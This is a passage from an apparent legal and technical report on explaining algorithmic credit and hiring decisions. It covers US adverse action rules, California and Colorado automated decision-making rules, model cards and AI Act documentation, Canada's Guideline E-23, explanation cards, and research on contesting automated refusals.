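Some refusals happen before or after a model runs. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to disclose that factor. An attribution for the model's score would not include that factor if the bankruptcy check is separate from the model.

Other lenders score an application first and then have a person review it. The reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. Suppose the example lender sent everyone with three points to an officer, who refused one of them after finding irregular payslips. SHAP could help identify the factors behind the three points, but the reason involving the payslips would have to come from the officer's notes. The US rule resembles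 the AI Act's requirement to explain the system's role as well as its output, though US lenders have worked with their rule for much longer.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that uses information from a credit reporting agency to tell the applicant so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It may list a fifth if one of the factors is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit.

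These key factors explain the agency's score, which is only one input to the lender's decision. A missed payment might be the main reason for a person's low score, while the lender refused them mainly because of their income. The CFPB therefore says that listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. The sample notice tells applicants that the agency took no part in the decision and cannot give specific reasons for it.

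A lender that uses a purchased credit score in its own model would need two explanations, one for its model and one for the model that produced the score. If it runs SHAP only on its own model, the top feature may be "credit score", and SHAP cannot explain how that score was calculated.

### Tests on lending models

The best-known evaluation of explanation tools for lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, published in 2022 by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. It tested whether tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME, could help lenders meet specific legal duties, including providing adverse action notices. The credit models tested ranged from simple regressions to more complex machine learning. Some tools identified features that mattered to a model's predictions, even for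 complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

That result is encouraging, but it does not show that a notice is accurate. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and a tool can name four features that matter while missing the four that matter most. The products have also changed since 2022.

More recent tests by Hwang and colleagues raise another problem. If the top feature changes from one run of SHAP to the next, the lender cannot be very confident which reason was the principal one. Using the whole of one of the commentary's two comparison groups as the baseline would make the letters repeatable and give the lender a legal reason for choosing that baseline.

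### The federal circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also warned that lenders using post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

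Under a second circular, 2023-03, lenders may not pick the nearest phrase from the sample notices if it does not describe the actual reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The same reasoning rules out "Excessive obligations in relation to income" for A.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, in a notice that covered 67 guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons, because Regulation B requires them and has no exception for complex models. Both circulars interpreted the regulation and could not add to it. However, lenders can no longer look to the 2022 circular for the CFPB's view of post-hoc methods. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but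 not to those on the statement of reasons.

### California's rules

From 1 January 2027, two states will require explanations well beyond lending. Businesses in California must comply from that date with new regulations on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy act, and a new Colorado law takes effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

California's rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If an employer's system ranks 200 job applicants, the applicant ranked 150th could use the rules if nobody read that file, but the applicant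 ranked 15th probably could not if a recruiter read the file and made the choice.

Before collecting the data, the business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the system produces, how the business uses it and what role humans play. It must also explain their right to opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, the business must offer either an alternative process or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.

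An attribution could show which features lowered the ranking of the applicant who placed 150th, but the employer would have to state the rank and explain that it read only the top 20 files.

These rules may not help Applicant A, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. Colorado's law applies to various kinds of data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

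### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops the old act's framework for "high-risk" systems and focuses on disclosure, correction and human review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new act.

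The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. Finally, it must explain how to correct wrong data and request a human review.

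The Colorado statute does not expressly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require the principal reasons "with specificity", in words close to Regulation B's. The law firm Fisher Phillips observes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the proposed rules go well beyond the statute.

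In three respects the August draft asks for more than Regulation B does:

- If a reason rests on a score, the organisation must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. One example is a tenant whose predicted risk of damaging the property was 82 out of 100.
- If a reason rests on an inference, the organisation must identify the inference and the data that produced it.
- An organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons breaks the law. This would write into a state rule much of what the CFPB's withdrawn circular said about complex models.

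The table sets out what an attribution could contribute in each state. It uses the August draft for Colorado's reasons and scores.

| Information | California | Colorado | Would an attribution supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's role and any human's role | Yes | Yes | No |
| The person's score or other output | On request | If it was a principal reason | No |
| How the system processed the data | On request | Only as part of the reasons | Partly |
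| Principal reasons | Not as a separate item | Yes | It can suggest them, if it is faithful |
| Sources of the data | Not in the notices described above | On request | No |

For a refused loan, Colorado largely defers to federal law. Under the August draft, a lender that sends A a proper ECOA notice needs to add only the details of the system, A's rights and how to exercise them. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed this clarity. The statute is a little stricter, because the federal notice is enough only if it also meets the state's requirements, which include describing the technology's role. A careful lender would therefore add a sentence on how it used A's points.

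The full state disclosure matters more where no federal notice is due. In one of the draft's examples, a bank's system sends a customer's credit card debt to collections. The sample letter gives the principal reason as inferences about the customer's likelihood of repaying, based on location, credit score and payment history. SHAP could produce that list, but the customer could not tell from the letter whether location or a missed payment had the most influence on the decision.

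Kerry Thornhill criticises this kind of explanation in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the revised draft of 6 October. "Employment information" gives a rejected job applicant nothing to investigate, but if the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it, and an attribution can provide only the factors.

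### The dispute over the final rules

Business groups think the October draft is too broad. It presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output and made a decision consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection has some merit, but the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and it is far better placed than the applicant to keep that evidence.

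Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as if-then cut-offs. Under that exclusion, the example lender could avoid the state's disclosure duties altogether if its staff had written its rule by hand, even though it could explain its decisions more easily than almost anyone else. Crenshaw also argues that revealing people's scores in response to access requests could let others reverse-engineer a model. One person's score reveals very little about a complex model, but thousands of scores together might reveal much more.

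Consumer groups, by contrast, complain that the draft rules are too lenient. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027 and has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Someone who receives a vague or false explanation can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the company under this law.

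## Model cards and technical documentation

An adverse action notice concerns one decision, whereas developers write documentation about a model as a whole. Buyers, regulators and sometimes the public can read this documentation before the model has assessed anyone. The best-known format is the model card.

### The nine sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to every model they release. Any documentation that came with models at the time contained very little about performance. The paper's main concern was errors that affect some groups more than others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she later helped to show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

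The card begins with *model details*, which give the developer, version, date, model type and a contact address. *Intended use* lists the purposes and users the developer had in mind and the uses to avoid. *Factors* covers anything that might affect the model's performance, such as the age of the people it assesses or the lighting in a photograph. *Metrics* describes how the developer measured performance and which decision thresholds it chose.

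Two sections describe the *evaluation data* and the *training data*, though Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep most details of its training data secret. *Quantitative analyses* gives the test results. *Ethical considerations* covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them, and *caveats and recommendations* lists remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

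The results should be broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Suppose a lending model wrongly refuses these shares of creditworthy applicants, with equal numbers in each of the four groups:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Men | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model card that gives results only by sex and only by age can hide a difference that appears when the two are combined. Mitchell and colleagues took this concern from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factory jobs.

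"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes sample cards for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. When the smile detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The first version of the toxic-comment classifier performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth version did much better. A card can therefore become misleading if the developer doesn't update it with each release.

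### Datasheets and system cards

A datasheet describes a dataset rather than a model. It covers what the data contain, why and how they were collected, and how they were processed.

A system card describes a deployed system, which may include several models as well as the rules and people around them. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) shows why this is needed by noting that one AI service can combine many models trained on different datasets. AI companies also use "system card" for the long safety reports they publish with new language models.

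For a lender, a datasheet would describe the past loans in the training data, and a model card would describe the model that scores applications. A system card would add the threshold for refusal, any bankruptcy check that runs before the model, and when a loan officer takes over.

### Why a card cannot explain one refusal

Everyone the model assesses gets the same card. Applicant A might learn from it that the model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, but not whether A is one of them. The card could include enough detail for A to work out the reason for the refusal only if the model were as simple as the example scorecard.

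A software vendor's model card may report error rates for a threshold that its customer doesn't use. The error rates on the smile detector's card, for example, apply to a threshold of 0.5. A lender that sets its own threshold will have different error rates from the ones its vendor measured.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people could use model cards to pursue remedies. This could work when an organisation ignores the limits stated in a card. The toxicity card rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals, so someone banned automatically from a website because of a toxicity score could cite the card. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by models.

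A model card's reliability also depends on its author. Mitchell and colleagues thought cards were unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading ones, so they recommended outside audits as well.

### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Article 53 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Annex XI lists what they must prepare for authorities, and Annex XII lists what they must give to companies that build the model into their own systems.

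| Model card | High-risk systems (Annex IV) | General-purpose models (Article 53, Annexes XI and XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Provider, version, architecture, general logic | Architecture, number of parameters, release date, licence |
| Intended use | Intended purpose, instructions for use | Intended tasks, acceptable use policies |
| Factors | Groups on which the system is meant to be used | No direct equivalent |
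| Metrics | Metrics for accuracy, robustness and discriminatory impact, and why they are appropriate | In detail only for models with systemic risk |
| Evaluation data | Main characteristics of the validation and test data | Type, origin and curation |
| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Type, origin and curation |
| Quantitative analyses | Accuracy overall and for specific groups, with signed test reports | Evaluation results |
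| Ethical considerations | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and how the provider manages them | Methods for detecting bias; adversarial testing for models with systemic risk |
| Caveats and recommendations | Limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Capabilities and limitations |
| No matching section | Human oversight, cybersecurity, later changes, monitoring after sale | Computing power and energy used |

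Annex IV covers nearly everything in a model card and much more, including "datasheets" on the training data. The main difference is its purpose, which is to demonstrate that the system complies with the Act. A provider that omits a required part of Annex IV has not met Article 11, whereas a developer can leave a section of a model card blank without consequence. Since the July 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps can use a simplified form, which the European Commission still has to establish.

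The annex requires the provider to assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's output, but it does not name any explanation method. For SHAP values, the baseline and value function belong in the technical documentation as well as in the instructions for use. The provider must also describe the system's "general logic". For the example lender, this description could give the whole rule, but for a large ensemble it might do little more than explain how such ensembles work.

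Article 11 gives the applicant no right to this file, which is written for national authorities and notified bodies. Providers of general-purpose models must give their documentation to authorities on request, and must give companies that build on the model a version that may leave out trade secrets. The public, including the applicant, gets only a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from supplying either version of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

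Suppose a company builds a credit-scoring system around a general-purpose model that reads payslips. The company would receive documentation of the model's limitations and would have to explain in its own Annex IV file how it integrated the model. If the model misread an applicant's payslip and the system refused credit as a result, neither document would record the error.

### How much developers disclose

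Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Developers therefore have some incentive to write one, although even an incomplete card can attract users.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle group, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

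The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models and what effects the models have. They published many evaluations but often gave too little detail about the methods for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

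The average score had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Companies that prepare their own reports also score considerably higher. Every company did so in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13. Some of the decline is still real. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

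The index counts only public information, so regulators may have what they need even when a score is low. It also does not cover the documentation behind ordinary credit-scoring models, most of which is seen only by the lender and its supervisors.

### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, will expect much of this documentation from federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies when its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI published the final version on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management*.

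Under the Canadian guideline, each institution must keep an inventory of every model that carries more than negligible risk. The inventory includes each model's version, data sources, approved uses, limitations, the people who reviewed and approved it, and the date of its next review. The guideline also requires someone independent of the developers to check the model, whereas a model card has no field for naming a reviewer.

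Explainability comes up throughout a model's life. Before development starts, the model's owner considers how much explainability is necessary. The institution sets requirements that can depend on the model's purpose, autonomy and potential impact on customers. The reviewer then confirms that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". Before the model goes into use, the institution reviews the requirements again and makes sure that explanations reach the right people.

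Banks often buy models from vendors that will not disclose how the models work. In the cover letter to *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle writes that OSFI, despite requests for leniency, made no exception for vendors' black-box models or for vendors that refuse to share documentation. Each institution must therefore obtain adequate documentation itself. An institution may, however, adopt a policy that allows limited use of a model before validation is complete.

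The guideline gives customers no right to an explanation. It defines model risk as possible harm to the institution, including legal and reputational harm. Under this definition, a misleading refusal letter matters mainly because the bank could lose money or trust.

### Explanation cards

None of these documents covers what a reader should conclude from a particular explanation. Günther and colleagues propose a card that accompanies a single explanation and states where it holds and how to read it. The provider of the explanation has to work out both, because the recipient cannot run the model.

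A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that she would need a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that neither the higher income nor the two extra years will cause the bank to refuse her again. The bank's counterfactual explanation does not guarantee this, since it gives the decision only for a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has exactly $14,000.

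Let $f$ be a score that leads to approval at $t$ or above, $x_0$ the applicant's data and $x_C$ the counterfactual. The counterfactual is stable if everyone in some box around $x_C$ gets approval:

$$f(x)\ge t\quad\text{for all } l<x<u$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the box. It is stable around the input if everyone in some box around $x_0$ gets a refusal and the same change would help all of them:

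$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)\quad\text{for all } l'<x<u'$$

Günther and colleagues prove that if the bank could be using any continuous function, a counterfactual with neither property is uninformative, meaning it rules out nothing about other applicants. Either property is enough to make it informative. Knowing that still higher savings would also lead to approval is not enough, because that applies only to people who match the counterfactual exactly in every other feature, and a randomly chosen applicant almost never will.

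### The loan card

Their sample loan card comes from a decision tree trained on credit data from southern Germany, with savings in Deutschmarks. The applicant has no savings, and the card contains four pieces of information:

- The applicant should open a savings account, put 100 DM in it and apply again.
- This advice holds as long as savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
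- A change in another feature, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could still lead to a refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is the most valuable part. Someone opening a savings account at a bank might well open a checking account on the same visit, and a plain counterfactual would not show that this could lose them the loan. A loan officer who read the card might also ask why the model works this way.

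The sample card has gaps, though. An applicant who saves exactly 100 DM has followed the advice but does not have savings "above" 100 DM. A 26-year-old applicant cannot tell whether the advice will still hold after their next birthday, because the age limit appears only in the description of similar applicants. Like any counterfactual, the advice holds only until the bank changes its model, but the card has no expiry date.

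For applicant A, a model card could state that lower debt leads to approval regardless of income and credit history. It could add that the lender refuses everyone with high debt and a low income. Together, these statements would leave four possible rules for the lender, compared with 64 under the closest counterfactual alone.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for a doctor who uses SHAP values to understand a prediction of heart disease. It plots the SHAP values of age for the patient and the 50 most similar patients. The software varies each patient's age, reruns the model and draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest resulting changes. The doctor should read the plot as roughly showing how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together. With the same model of 100 small trees, the plot was usable for one patient but not for another.

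### Whether the cards would satisfy the AI Act

Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers comply with Article 13 by helping deployers interpret an output and making the limits of the explanation clear. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the instructions for use come with the system, before there is any output for a card to explain. The provider would still have to explain in the instructions how it makes the cards and how often they are of no use.

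The argument is weaker for Article 86, because a card covers only the model and the applicant is also entitled to know what role the system played in the decision. Günther and colleagues suggest that the deployer use the card to help prepare its own explanation, which seems right.

Under the GDPR, the loan card improves on the closest counterfactual because it names more of the data the bank used. However, its list of other relevant features ends in "etc.", and it twice describes what "may" happen. In its draft guidance, the Dutch authority tells organisations to avoid the word "may". The bank could fix both problems by listing every feature and testing the most likely changes on its model.

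### What the cards cost

Günther and colleagues do not report how much computation a card requires, but this clearly depends on the model. A card for a single decision tree requires almost none. The program follows the tree's tests to the leaf that contains the counterfactual, and the results along the way define a box of feature values within which everyone is approved.

With a thousand trees, the lender can't read the box off a single leaf. It could use the overlap of the leaves from all thousand trees, but that overlap may be tiny. It could instead propose a larger box and test random points inside it. If 3,000 points all lead to approval, the lender can be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than about 0.1% of the box. This takes little computing time but doesn't provide the formal guarantee, which allows no exceptions.

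SHAP cards take more computation because they require SHAP values for 51 people instead of one. TreeSHAP is fast enough for this, but the general-purpose version of SHAP that Hwang and colleagues tested took nearly ten seconds per borrower. At that speed, one card would take about eight minutes, not counting the reruns for the dotted lines.

### Whether applicants can use them

Nobody has yet tested explanation cards on applicants. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, though they cite research by VanNostrand and others in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they came with a region instead of a single point. That finding is encouraging for the loan card's central idea, but readers of the card must also keep track of several conditions and exceptions. The SHAP card is even harder to follow, and its designers acknowledge that it is more technical.

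### When nothing follows from the explanation

Some cards will have to include an instruction to draw no conclusion from the explanation. The region around a counterfactual may be too small for any real person to stay inside, or the dotted lines on a SHAP card may be too far apart. Günther and colleagues think a card with this instruction is working properly, since the alternative is a misleading explanation.

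The mathematical test for an informative explanation misses some of these cases. SHAP values with a stability guarantee pass it if the tolerances for all features add up to less than the person's score. For someone with a score of 0.8 and tolerances that add up to 0.7, similar people could score anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The card would count as informative even though the doctor would learn almost nothing from it. A provider therefore needs a stricter standard for deciding when a card is worth sending.

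A warning may be enough for a doctor, who can ignore the plot and examine the patient, but a lender may still have to give a refused applicant reasons. The lender could look for a counterfactual with a larger region, which will usually require more of the applicant, such as a balance of $16,000 instead of $14,000. If it can't find one, it could switch to a simpler model or have a person decide.

A lender will also be tempted to send only the counterfactual, without the explanation card. An authority with access to the model could detect this by testing points around the counterfactual, which makes an explanation card easier to audit than most of a model card's contents. Auditing would be easier still if providers had to record the share of unusable cards in their Annex IV documentation, as part of assessing the measures that help deployers interpret the output.

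## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge the decision

Applicant A can accept the refusal, pay off some debt and apply again, which is called recourse. Or A can argue that the lender should have approved the loan. A decision is contestable if the person has the means to make that argument.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) treat recourse and contestation as counterparts. A loan applicant who seeks recourse assumes the lender was right that they would not have repaid, and tries to change their situation so that they would repay and the lender would approve the loan. An applicant who contests the decision believes they would have repaid all along and wants the lender to correct it.

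The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, and in *Dun & Bradstreet* the CJEU tied the explanation to that right. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies contestability as one of five purposes of explanation duties in EU law, along with others such as reducing the information imbalance between companies and individuals. Technical research has concentrated instead on recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a different decision. "With lower debt we would have approved the loan" is useful advice, but it gives the applicant no argument that the refusal was wrong.

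### The case against post-hoc explanations

The argument that post-hoc methods cannot support a challenge has three premises:

1. To overturn a decision, the person must show an error.
2. An attribution describes what the model did, not whether it was right.
3. The company that made the decision chooses the explanation method and its settings, and has an interest in the outcome.

A person usually has to show an error to win a dispute, but not to start one. Under the GDPR, they can ask for human intervention and express their point of view without proving anything, so a reasonable suspicion is enough. A decision can also be unlawful even if it is accurate. If a lender uses ethnic origin because it correlates with default, an applicant needs to show that the lender used it, not that the prediction was wrong.

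Attributions only describe the model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes further, arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This argument is right about LIME's surrogate but less convincing for SHAP, whose values follow from the model's own outputs. It does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed by running the model. Still, even a perfect description of the example lender's scorecard would not show A whether high debt deserves two points.

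In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) focus mainly on the conflict of interest between those who explain a decision and those affected by it. When developers debug a model, everyone involved wants the most useful explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has little incentive to provide a revealing one. The bank also chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference cases, and often no option is objectively correct.

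Bordt and colleagues showed how much these choices matter even for ordinary models. On the German Credit dataset, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree ensemble also worked for a logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear regression and a random forest had similarly low error rates, but the linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature and the random forest had none. Other researchers have shown that companies can deliberately make explanations look harmless.

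The lender and the applicant do share some interests, though, because a lender loses money when it refuses people who would have repaid. Rules can also remove some of the lender's choices, as the commentary on Regulation B does by describing two comparison groups. Bordt and colleagues note that a provider has a reason to tell the truth if it must keep dealing with the recipient, because a false explanation would make the recipient trust it less later. A lender may never deal with A again, but it will deal with its regulator for years. It therefore has some reason to be truthful but much less reason to be helpful, and with 100 true counterfactuals available, it could send the least useful one.

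### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues define errors by the decision-maker's own standards. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can hardly object to its own standards.

In their notation, 1 stands for repayment and for approval, so it has the opposite meaning from the 1 in the example lender's output. Let $y$ be 1 if the person would repay, and let $\tau$ be the chance of repayment above which the lender approves. There are then three decisions to compare:

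$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\mathbf{1}[\,p(x)>\tau\,],\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf{1}[\,\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\,]$$

The lender would make decision $d^*$ if it knew whether the person would repay. It would make $d(x)$ if it knew only the person's true features $x$ and the real share $p(x)$ of people with those features who repay. It actually makes $\hat d(\tilde x)$, based on the model's estimate $\hat p$ of that share and the recorded data $\tilde x$, which may contain mistakes.

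Suppose the lender approves anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. If 95% of people with A's features repay, refusing A is wrong by the lender's own threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues call this decision epistemically contestable. If only 80% repay, refusing A is correct given A's features, but the decision is normatively contestable if A would have repaid. The lender would refuse all of 100 people like A, including the 80 who would have repaid.

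The two weaker levels concern people similar to A rather than A.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the person would do | Facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the person's true features justify | Wrong data, or conflict between equally good models |
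| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels justify reversing A's refusal, because almost every model is wrong about somebody.

### When an explanation looks absurd

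Supporters of explanations often expect people to use common sense to judge them. If an explanation shows that the model does something absurd, the person affected by the decision seems to have grounds for a complaint.

Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in a deep decision tree they trained on German Credit. The tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Two requests this similar should get the same decision, so the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

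The rule that similar people should get the same decision has exceptions. Any lender that uses a threshold will treat some nearly identical people differently, and an 18-year-old may be able to take out a loan that a 17-year-old legally cannot.

For the same applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money improved the chance of approval. If a larger loan never actually makes repayment more likely, some of the model's estimates near this applicant must be wrong. This holds as long as LIME's surrogate fits closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variation the loan-amount weight produces by itself. But a wrong estimate may still lead to the right decision. With a 50% threshold, a model correctly approves someone whose real chance of repayment is 55%, even if it estimates that chance at 90%.

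The counterfactual is more useful when combined with the rule that larger loans are never safer. Under that rule, anyone who qualifies for a loan of 1,382 should also qualify for one of 1,344. The bank must either approve the applicant or admit that it would have been wrong to lend the larger amount, in which case it could still uphold the refusal.

An anchor can conflict with a belief about what should be enough for a loan. A smaller tree refused all 83 training applicants who had certain types of checking account and wanted to borrow for more than 31.5 months. Ten of them had enough savings for approval under the rule of thumb in the example. If the rule of thumb is correct, the tree was wrong about those ten, but the other 73 can't conclude anything certain about their own cases from this. The ten also don't need the anchor to show the error, because the rule of thumb and the refusal letter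 are enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues expect a version of SHAP to do even worse than LIME, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant.

These results concern what a person can prove, so an absurd explanation may still be a good reason to ask for a review. But A's explanations are not absurd. Anyone would expect high debt, low income and a short history to count against A, even if the refusal were a mistake.

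### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Wrong data are the clearest grounds for reversing a decision. Suppose the debts in A's file belong to someone else. With the correct figure, A has two points and the lender's own rule approves the loan. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its rule is unreliable.

Correcting a mistake doesn't always change the decision. If the lender wrongly recorded A's income as low, correcting it would leave A with three points and still no loan. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. A could then find out which mistakes are worth proving.

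A can also point to facts that the model ignored. Suppose the file is accurate, but A has signed a contract for a much better-paid job that starts next month. People with A's recorded features may have an 80% chance of repaying, and those who also have such a contract a 95% chance. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also present a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

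That proof works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose 95 out of 100 similar applicants would repay, and a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all, making five mistakes. The lender then learns a new fact that distinguishes 20 of them, of whom only 15 would repay. It refuses all 20 and now makes 15 mistakes. It is still better off by its own standards, because a lender using a 90% threshold considers one default as bad as nine wrongly refused customers. Considering new facts is therefore still sensible, but it will not always help applicants as a group.

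The lender rarely has a model that can process the new facts, so A has to persuade a person. Applicants also tend to volunteer only the facts that help them, so a careful lender will ask about the rest.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, so the same process can produce many models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. If the recorded data are correct, the chance that a model from this process decides wrongly about A satisfies

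$$\Pr\bigl(\hat d\neq d\bigr)\;\ge\;\min\bigl\{\Pr(\hat d=1),\;\Pr(\hat d=0)\bigr\}$$

Suppose the process leads to a refusal for A 70% of the time and an approval 30% of the time. The process then has at least a 30% chance of getting A's case wrong, because 70% of the models are wrong if A should get the loan and 30% are wrong if A should not. The lender can estimate this minimum by training, say, 100 models and counting how many refuse A and how many approve.

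Disagreement among the models is better grounds for a review than for a reversal, since the refusal could still be correct. Even if all the models agreed, the refusal could be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data. The lender also has to draw the models at random, without regard to who is asking, or it could pick a set that agrees with its decision.

### Whether the GDPR already gives a right to this evidence

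Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all of this. Article 22 lets them express their point of view, which could include submitting facts that the model ignored. Under Recital 71, controllers should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, and the most direct way to find inaccuracies is to show people their data. They also think the right to an explanation is broad enough to cover what-if access and, arguably, disagreement between models.

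They accept that this could be expensive and might expose trade secrets. But they argue that the right to contest could otherwise become meaningless, and that a company that cannot support challenges perhaps should not automate the decision.

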